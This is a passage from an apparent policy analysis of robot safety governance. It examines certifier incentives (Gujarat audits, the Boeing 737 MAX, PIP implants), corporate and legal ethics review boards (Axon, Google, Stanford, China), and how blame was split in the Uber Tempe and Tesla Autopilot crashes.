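The best evidence about who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year randomised trial of a different system in 473 plants.

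About half the plants kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians visited a random sample of plants soon after the audits and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a kind of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest auditors.

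The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical variation among plants, with most of the drop at the worst polluters. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator ordered that auditors be assigned at random across the state.

The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements. Robot certifiers also differ from Gujarat's auditors. They are often large international companies that could lose customers in many industries after a scandal over one robot. Their judgments can also be harder to check, because two competent assessors may honestly disagree about a humanoid's software, while a second measurement the next week can expose an auditor who invents a reading.

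Still, European manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, just as plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Rules requiring assessors to resist financial pressure don't remove it. The trial is good reason to expect some false approvals in Europe, though not necessarily as many as in Gujarat.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but it had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. According to the US transport department's inspector general, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this programme.

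In 2020, a committee of the House of Representatives found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the simulator test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. It also cited an internal survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded had perceived possible undue pressure.

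Boeing had also made MCAS much more powerful during development. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA was not fully aware of how the system had changed. An assessor who approves an early version of a humanoid's software could likewise miss later changes.

In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged. Suing the certifier is difficult in the United States. In a 1984 case about an earlier Boeing aircraft, the Supreme Court held that people could not sue the government over how thoroughly the FAA chose to check manufacturers' work.

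The Machinery Regulation would not allow Boeing's arrangement in quite this form, because a notified body must be independent of the manufacturer. But the Regulation lets manufacturers assess most machines entirely by themselves, which is more freedom than Boeing had. Even an independent assessor may depend on the manufacturer's engineers to explain how a humanoid balances, since few other people know. The most direct lesson for robots comes from the mistaken assumption about pilots. If a manufacturer assumes in its safety file that a supervisor will react in one second, the assessor should ask for supervisors' measured reaction times.

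### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel listed in its official documents. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body separate from TÜV SÜD, had approved PIP's quality system and inspected it regularly. But it announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the evidence. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison. Because the company was bankrupt, many women tried to claim compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

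Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or read the company's business records. But if the notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court added that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, but said that when they owed patients money was a matter for national law.

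Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice later that year. In 2020, in a health insurer's case, the same court held that a notified body could in principle owe damages to patients if it culpably neglected its duties. French courts disagreed with one another. A commercial court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned that judgment in 2018. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

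A robot manufacturer could commit a similar fraud by submitting one version of its software for assessment and selling another. This should be easier to detect than the wrong gel inside an implant. Anyone with access to the robot's software can compute its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the program changes, and compare it with the one on the certificate. A notified body may also make surprise visits to machine makers under the procedure for approving quality systems. Comparing fingerprints would not, however, reveal an honest mistake about how the robot behaves.

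The judgments concern medical devices, so they don't settle what a notified body owes a warehouse worker, but they suggest she would have to show more than that the certified robot hurt her. She would probably need evidence that the assessor missed or ignored a warning sign, such as a test report describing the same strange turn. Product liability gives her an easier claim against the manufacturer, so the claim against the certifier matters most if the manufacturer has no money left, as happened with PIP.

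### The Figure AI lawsuit

An outside body can examine only what a manufacturer submits. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed him for raising safety concerns, and DigiconAsia reports that his claims include whistleblower retaliation under California's labour law.

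Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes the main allegations. Gruendel says that when he joined, Figure had no formal safety procedures or risk assessments for its robots. He says that in July 2025 he measured impacts with, by his calculation, more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee.

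Accounts of Gruendel's claims about the emergency stop differ slightly. According to Gizmodo, he alleges that Figure began to cooperate on adding a stop button to protect its staff, then more or less abandoned it. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post, lists an emergency stop certification among the safety features that Figure allegedly removed or downgraded. The law firm DDG writes that Gruendel had recommended maintaining a certified emergency stop system and had complained in writing about the end of work on safety certification. The allegation therefore seems to be that Figure gave up trying to certify the stop. None of these accounts describes an outside body withdrawing a certificate.

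Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says that he had received a raise and a good review weeks earlier, and that Figure attributed his dismissal to a change in business direction. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls* that Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial. No court appears to have ruled on whether his account is true.

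If the claim is true, an outside certifier would not have prevented the danger to Figure's staff, because the company could stop seeking the certificate. The European rules have a similar limit, since the Machinery Regulation does not cover machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. For their safety, people who work on prototypes depend on their employer and on colleagues willing to object. A certifier could help them a little by reporting to a regulator whenever a manufacturer abandons an assessment after a bad result.

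### What would settle the question

The EU could find out how reliable its certificates are by repeating the Gujarat trial with machines. For half the applications, a public authority would choose the notified body at random and pay it from a fund that all manufacturers contributed to. For the rest, manufacturers would choose and pay as they do now. A separate laboratory would then buy certified machines on the open market and repeat the tests without warning.

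If the current system wrongly approves 10% of machines and the new one only 2%, the trial would need about 140 models in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. There may not be 280 certified models with learned safety functions for many years. The EU could start with light curtains and other ordinary safety components, which sell in large numbers and are easy to retest. The results would show how much certifiers' incentives matter, but not how well certifiers understand humanoids.

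Finding out whether certificates predict behaviour would require comparing certified robots' laboratory results with their records at work. Operators would have to report dangerous movements as well as injuries, along with the software version and hours worked. If robots that did better in the tests made no fewer dangerous movements in warehouses, assessors would need different tests.

Lawmakers could settle the certifier's liability much sooner by stating in the Machinery Regulation when an injured person can claim compensation from a careless notified body. At present, whether the worker with the broken shoulder can claim may depend on the country she works in.

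## Can an ethics board stop a robot?

Because ethics review comes first, a board could reject a dangerous robot before there is anything to certify or switch off. Whether the rejection has any effect depends on who set up the board and what happens to people who ignore it. A university committee can usually prevent a trial with volunteers, but most company boards can only give advice.

### The Charter's code for committees

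The Charter on Robotics that the European Parliament attached to its 2017 resolution describes a fairly strong committee. Its members should have no conflicts of interest with the researchers or the people who run the organisation. They should include experts in robotics research and at least one ethics specialist, and the committee should also hear lay views.

Under the Charter, research organisations should monitor each approved project until it ends, and more closely if the risk is greater. If a monitoring report raises serious concerns, the committee should demand a full account and review the project again. If the committee finds that researchers are conducting a study unethically, it should consider withdrawing its approval, and the study should stop, at least for a time.

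If the prototype humanoid had swung a box close to someone's head in the third week of the volunteer trial, this code would have allowed the committee to end the trial. But the code leaves monitoring to the organisation doing the research, so the committee would have learned about the swing only if somebody there reported it.

### What research ethics committees may consider

The Common Rule, a set of US federal regulations on research with human subjects, lets these committees, called institutional review boards, reject a study, demand changes or suspend a study they have already approved. The institution's managers can't overrule a rejection, though they can block a study the board approved. Each board must have at least five members, including one with no other connection to the institution.

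An ethics board has limited power to stop a robot. The Common Rule applies mainly to research that the federal government funds or conducts, so an American company testing a warehouse humanoid with its own money usually doesn't need a board's approval. The rule also protects only the people researchers are studying, not passersby. Under the rule, boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks of a study.

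The board that approved the volunteer trial could therefore ask whether the robot might hit a volunteer, but had no authority to ask whether warehouses would later buy the robot and give one supervisor 20 of them to watch. The worker with the broken shoulder never took part in a study, so her accident was outside the board's remit. Under the Charter's slightly broader code, committees should also consider the legitimate interests of others with a stake in the research, but the code still covers only research with human participants.

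The restriction makes sense because almost any advance in robotics could eventually hurt somebody. A committee that could reject research because of how others might use it could block a lot of valuable work based on guesses. But the restriction means that somebody else has to consider the dangers after sale.

Committees also make mistakes within their remit. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, made up a surgical gel and a company to make it, then sent a plan to test the gel on patients to three commercial review boards. Two rejected the plan as too risky. The third, Coast IRB, approved it, and closed soon after the investigators revealed the deception. Three boards are too few to show how common such approvals are, but commercial boards earn fees from the companies whose studies they review, much as Gujarat's auditors did from the factories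 they inspected.

### Review as a condition of funding

*ESR* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, describes Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which tried to cover the risks that institutional review boards leave out. Most AI research at Stanford did not require approval from the institutional review board, but researchers often needed funding, so the designers attached the new review to an internal grant programme.

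The programme first judged the proposals on their merits, as usual, and sent those it wanted to fund to the ethics panel, which was made up of academics from several disciplines. The researchers had to provide a statement of the risks their work posed to society, to groups within it and to the world, and how they would reduce them. The panel then discussed the statement with them and could ask for changes. The programme could not release the money until this process was complete.

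Researchers submitted a project's goals and general design, without the detailed procedures that an institutional review board needs, so the panel could intervene while the project was still easy to change. A team planning a warehouse humanoid, for example, might have had to say who would share the aisles with it. If the panel thought people should stay out of the aisles, the team could design the robot for that from the start.

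The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. The problems it raised most often were harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people the research would affect, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. In a later survey, every researcher who responded was willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. Because few people responded, the true figure could be between 37% and 77%.

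These results suggest that researchers will receive such a review well, which matters because people who resent a review may disclose as little as possible. The results are weaker evidence that the review made anything safer. A researcher might count an extra paragraph about risks as an influence on the design, and the survey did not track whether the projects hurt anyone.

The panel also relied on persuasion. If discussion failed, it could recommend that the programme refuse the grant, but according to *ESR* such recommendations will probably be rare. A robot company with private investors doesn't need the grant.

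### Boards that companies appoint

Many robots come from companies that no research ethics committee or university funder oversees. Some of these companies appoint their own ethics boards, which differ from those committees and funders mainly in that they can require little of the company.

| | Research ethics committee | Stanford's funding review | Company board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Research with human participants | Risks to society from projects seeking a grant | Whatever the company shows it |
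| Who appoints it | Usually the research institution | The university | The company |
| Is approval compulsory? | Yes, for research the law covers | Researchers must complete the review to get the money | Usually not |
| Can it halt work? | Yes, it can reject or suspend a study | It can advise the funder to refuse the grant | Usually not |

One advantage of a company board is that it may see products long before the public does and can consider what will happen after they go on sale. A board at the humanoid's manufacturer could have asked about the warehouse aisle. Problems arise when the company dislikes the board's advice.

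### Axon and the Taser-armed drone

Axon makes Taser stun guns and is the dominant American supplier of police body cameras. In 2018 the company appointed an AI ethics board of outside experts, including computer scientists, police chiefs and privacy specialists. Axon promised that the board would meet twice a year and that the company would publish one or two reports a year on the board's work.

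The board had some early success. In 2019 it advised Axon not to put face recognition on body cameras, because of concerns about accuracy and bias, and the company agreed. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that provided the board's staff, describes the decision in *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off its products*.

The board later spent more than a year on a proposal for a drone armed with a Taser. Axon wanted a small pilot in which police would use the drone only if it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need.

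On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it had formally begun developing a remotely operated Taser drone that could incapacitate a gunman in less than 60 seconds. It planned to station the drones in schools and other public places, alongside a network of cameras. Axon's ethics board had never considered using them against mass shootings, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, said he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board before announcing the plan, as its operating principles required.

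Nine of the board's 12 members resigned on 6 June. They wrote that they had always known their role was "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. But they could not accept that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them and rushed into a plan that relied on constant surveillance, which they had warned against for years. Smith had already defended the announcement in an Associated Press interview cited in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). He thought the drone might save lives and that the public should be discussing it.

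Axon then paused the project. In a statement quoted by Police Magazine, Smith acknowledged that the company's enthusiasm had led it to "move quickly" and said that the delivery date he had mentioned was never a launch timeline.

### What Axon did next

In September 2022 Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council to advise it on a limited number of products each year. The company called the council independent, although an Axon executive vice-president led it. A year later, The Markup could find no public reports from the council, and the old board's reports seemed to have disappeared from Axon's website.

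In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can make a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle to distract people. That September Axon told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale but was still exploring the idea. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists Sky-Hero's indoor drones among its products. In November 2026 the company announced a $1.2 billion deal to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones*, 2026).

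Axon has also returned to face recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon body cameras worn by about 50 officers, with watch lists of roughly 7,000 people. Axon (2025) wrote that it was going ahead "with insights from" its new council. Smith argued that the technology had become much more accurate. Friedman told the Associated Press, in an article republished by Sentinel Colorado, that the company should disclose its evaluations and that there had been too little public debate and testing.

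The old board's advice on face recognition therefore held for about six years, a substantial delay for a body with no formal power. It may have held because Axon largely agreed with it at the time. The drone is a better test of the board's power because the company wanted to go ahead and the board did not.

### Google's council

Google's experience with an ethics board was shorter. On 26 March 2019 it announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise on the ethics of its AI. The council was to meet four times that year.

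More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, over her views on transgender people, immigration and climate change. Critics also objected to the appointment of the head of a drone company. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, which had never met.

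Google's council couldn't have stopped a robot, because it had no power to reject projects. Its failure shows how a company's control over appointments can weaken a board before it gives any advice. Google's staff had no say in who would represent the public, and many did not trust the choice. But a board whose members all share the employees' views might not represent the public either.

### What a resignation can achieve

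Defenders of advisory boards can point out that Axon's board had more influence by resigning than by voting. The company announced the drone despite the 8–4 vote, and paused it when nine members publicly resigned. Without the board, reporters might never have learned that outside experts had studied the idea for more than a year and advised against even a small pilot. Smith could still have built the drone, but he would have had to explain why he was ignoring their advice, which is a form of answerability.

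It is hard to know how much the resignations contributed, because the announcement alarmed many other people and Smith attributed the company's change of course to the public discussion in general. Members can also resign only once, and those who left Axon's board gave up the "unparalleled view" they had valued of what the company was considering. In January 2023 some of them published a report, which Axon was free to ignore, recommending that any such drones require approval from local lawmakers and that a human always make the decision to use force.

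A company's ethics board also has no control over the company's competitors. In autumn 2026 a high school in Deltona, Florida, began using drones designed to confront a gunman. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) describes a plan for 39 of them, flown by pilots in a control room in Texas. According to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, they carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and can ram someone at up to 60 miles per hour. The drone company says its pilots will ask local police for permission to use force but will not wait for it in an emergency. Nobody has yet used the drones in a real shooting.

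Unlike Axon's, these drones have no Taser. People fly them, so it is relatively clear who controls them. But they raise some of the questions Axon's board had spent a year on, such as how accurate the weapon is and who decides to use it. A veto at Axon would not have affected them. Legislators in Florida and Georgia did have a say, because they approved about $550,000 per state for trials. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics is good but that "law needs to be a backstop".

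### Compulsory review in China

China has put ethics review into law for companies as well as universities. Under trial rules from the science ministry and other government bodies, in force since December 2023, an organisation whose research touches on sensitive ethical questions must set up a review committee of at least seven members, some from outside the organisation. The committee must check approved projects regularly and can suspend or end them.

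The rules avoid the main limit of American review boards by covering research without human participants if it could endanger health, public order or the environment. A committee may therefore consider people who will meet the robot later. A second group of experts, arranged by the authorities, must also review the committee's decision for seven kinds of research, including the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health. A warehouse humanoid that chooses its own movements near people could well qualify.

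In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft rules specifically for AI. Under the draft, committees would examine whether people can control a system and trace responsibility for what it does. A company could also have an outside ethics service centre conduct the review, which might help a small robot maker that can't find seven qualified people for a committee.

On paper, this is the strongest of the systems described here, because review is compulsory, covers the public and includes a check from outside the company. Its weak point is the first stage, where the company appoints the committee that reviews its work. The second review corrects for this only if somebody classifies the project as one of the seven kinds. There is little public evidence of how often Chinese committees reject projects that companies want, so it is hard to tell whether they stop dangerous robots or mainly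 produce paperwork. These rules govern a robot's development, while China's planned ethics standard for humanoids would set requirements for the finished robot.

### Designing a stronger board

Companies elsewhere could give their boards more power. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier divide the design of a board into five choices: what it is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and what resources it has.

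Axon's board had expert members and a professional staff, so it did reasonably well on membership and resources. It was weak on legal form and decision-making, because the company had created it, could replace it and did not have to obey it. A company could fix this by making the board a separate legal body with guaranteed funding, and by writing into the company's constitution that certain products need the board's approval. Under those rules, Smith could not have begun developing the drone after the board voted 8–4 against a much smaller project.

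If an ethics board's vote is binding, a company may hesitate to create the board, or may define its powers so narrowly that it never reviews the difficult products. An advisory board may hear about more ideas, and earlier, because it seems less threatening. One compromise would be to keep the board advisory on most matters but require its approval before a robot carries a weapon or works among people without a barrier.

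Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems*, focus more on the company than on its ethics board. They recommend that the company publish an ethical code, protect employees who raise concerns, train everyone in ethics, assess the ethical risks of every new product and act on the findings. It should also publish the board's membership and terms of reference. Finally, it must sincerely care about ethics, which they admit is hard to prove.

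Protecting employees may matter more than it seems, because a board depends on what the company tells it. If Robert Gruendel's allegations about Figure AI are true, the people who knew most about the dangers of its humanoids worked for the company, and an ethics board could have helped only if they were free to speak to it. Publishing a board's terms of reference would let outsiders see whether it had any power, although it would not give the board any.

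### Do members answer for what they approve?

An ethics board with the power to stop a robot should also have to explain why it did not use that power. The Charter says that ethics review should be accountable and open to scrutiny. In practice, the institution is often held responsible for what its committee does.

In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. Federal officials found that the review board had failed to obtain published evidence that the chemical could damage the lungs, and that it did not discuss most studies individually at its meetings. They suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. The suspension gave the university a strong reason to improve its reviews, but it also halted the work of hundreds of researchers who had nothing to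 do with the study or the board.

Chinese law holds ethics committee members more directly responsible. Under the 2023 rules, members who help a project win approval by fraud, or who neglect their duties, can face penalties and may have to pay compensation. This should encourage them to read proposals carefully, but it might also make them reject anything unusual, since they won't be punished for rejecting a robot that would have been useful.

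Members of an advisory board can hardly deserve blame for what a company's robot does if the company ignores their advice. If they approve a robot that later hurts someone, they should at least explain their advice, but the company made the decision and should not be able to pass the blame to them. Otherwise the company can use their approval as an excuse, as the agencies that Ben Green criticises use human oversight. Members who voted in favour also have more to explain than those who voted against, which is one reason for boards to publish their votes and reasoning. If a board publishes nothing, an injured person may not learn that it reviewed the robot.

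### What would settle the question

Investigators could adapt the fictitious-gel test to robots by sending 100 research ethics committees a plan for a trial in which volunteers work beside a humanoid. The plan would contain a serious flaw hidden in the details, such as a stop button that the supervisor can't reach from where she stands. The share of committees that approved it would probably be within about 10 percentage points of the rate among all such committees. The investigators would have to reveal the deception before any trial began.

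A funder could test Stanford's approach by asking every successful applicant to write a statement of risks and sending a random half of the statements to a panel. Experts who did not know which projects the panel had reviewed would then compare the final designs. If 40% of the reviewed projects and 20% of the others added a worthwhile safeguard, the funder would need about 80 projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 41 proposals a year, that would take about four years.

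Company ethics boards are too few and too different from one another to test in a trial. The most useful evidence would be a public list of every product a board advised against, noting whether the company was selling it five years later. Researchers could then compare boards whose votes bind the company with boards that only advise. They would also have to check how many products each board reviewed, because a company can avoid objections by not consulting its board about the robots it is determined to build.

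## Whom do people, courts and investigators hold responsible?

After an accident, people will notice the supervisor with the stop button, but they may forget that an ethics board reviewed the robot. Experiments and real crashes give some idea of how much people would blame the supervisor and whether she would deserve it.

### When the human and the machine both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a back-up driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. In some versions only the back-up made a mistake, swerving into a pedestrian the main driver would have avoided. In others the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the back-up failed to intervene, much as the warehouse supervisor failed to stop the robot. Participants rated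 blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

In the first study, which had 786 participants, a driver that made the only mistake scored about 64 points more than one that made none. Whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. When both made mistakes, the human scored about 17 points more than the machine, mainly because sharing control with a human lowered the machine's score. A machine driver scored 68 with another machine as back-up, but 57 with a human back-up who made the same mistake.

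A second study, with 382 participants, found a similar gap in blame between the human and the machine. But in later studies the gap was about 11 points among 375 people and less than 3 points among 2,000. The human got more blame in all five studies, so the direction of the gap is fairly well established, but it was smallest in the largest study.

Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient towards manufacturers, and suggest that national safety rules may work better than letting juries set the standard. Their evidence of leniency is indirect, because the machine's score combines ratings of the car with ratings of the company that designed it, so it doesn't show how lenient people were towards the company.

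### Holding a switch and having control

*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, describes two online experiments in which a total of 780 participants read about a patient who died because hospital software wrongly gave them low priority. Participants judged how responsible the software was, along with the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

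In the first experiment, 260 participants each read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to approve every decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the software was running. They judged her about equally responsible in the first two. Her rating in the third differed from both by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, and the ratings of the IT staff and the board changed by more than 0.73 standard deviations. People probably blamed the nurse much less, and the others more, once she could no longer intervene.

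If people judge robots in the same way, they will blame a supervisor who only holds a stop button about as much as one who approves every movement. That seems unfair, because the second supervisor has a chance to think about each movement first.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the software satisfied the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it violated them, people held the IT staff and the board more responsible. The effect accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% in ratings of the board, which is small by the usual conventions, though the abstract calls it pronounced. Participants evidently noticed the poor design, since they blamed the people behind it, but their ratings of the nurse who had to work with it hardly changed.

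Written scenarios let researchers isolate the effect of the nurse's role by changing it while keeping the death and the mistake the same, which no court case allows. But participants may spend a few minutes on a scenario that already states who made a mistake, while jurors have to work that out from conflicting evidence and then agree with one another. Nobody loses their job or freedom because of a participant's rating, either. Ratings also can't establish who deserves blame, because most people may be wrong about that.

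### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's driving software had been controlling the car, a Volvo, for about 19 minutes. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat and could take over by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The table below is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

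| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
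| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. The software's designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

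Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the driver a chance to take over, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. If the maximum permitted braking couldn't prevent a collision when the delay ended, the software would not brake hard even to make the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

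Uber had arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and there was no mechanism for deciding which command the brakes should follow if the systems conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research organisation's test with a dummy also found that the system would avoid the collision or greatly reduce the speed.

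Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone. A camera facing her showed that she looked down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked only after it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed she had not.

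The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also listed failings at Uber that contributed to the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car, partly so that it could run more cars. It had no dedicated safety manager. It rarely checked camera recordings that could show whether drivers were watching the road, even though it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in less than a year. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which it thought drugs might have influenced.

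A county prosecutor investigated Uber and cleared it of criminal charges, according to Awad and Levine. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that Uber quickly settled with the family of Herzberg, the woman killed, and that prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide in September 2020. That charge carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed probation, the felony could become a misdemeanour.

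### Was the safety driver a moral crumple zone?

Some of the facts in Tempe fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Uber's engineers relied on Vasquez to handle the emergencies their software could not, and the software warned her only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system properly because it rarely fails. Uber should have expected this, because it had removed the second driver and did not check on the remaining one.

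Other facts count against her. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly, but she had a clear line of sight for the whole 5.6 seconds. Two seconds might have been too short even for some attentive drivers, since the average in the takeover studies was longer. But Uber told its drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, which should have helped them react faster, and even late braking would have softened the impact.

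She also knew what her job was. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered pedestrians who cross in unexpected places, and had driven the same route 73 times with the software in control. Uber banned phone use and could dismiss drivers for it. The programme started at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her distraction was a choice and not just a lapse. It would be harder to blame her if her attention had drifted after an hour of watching an empty road.

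Vasquez therefore had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame. But people at the company had also chosen to switch off the Volvo's braking and remove the second driver, and they had weeks to think about those choices. If the company had made either choice differently, Herzberg might well have survived. Tempe is an example of an operator who deserved some of the blame but took more than her share.

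Uber did bear some responsibility in other ways. It compensated the family, explained its software to investigators and accepted a duty to prevent another crash. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, left the Volvo's braking on and used a camera that alerted drivers who looked away. But only Vasquez received a criminal punishment. This may be partly because her phone records made the case against her simple, while many people shared responsibility for the company's failings.

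### A jury divides the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025), Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault because he was distracted.

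In August 2025 a Miami jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The damages were $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

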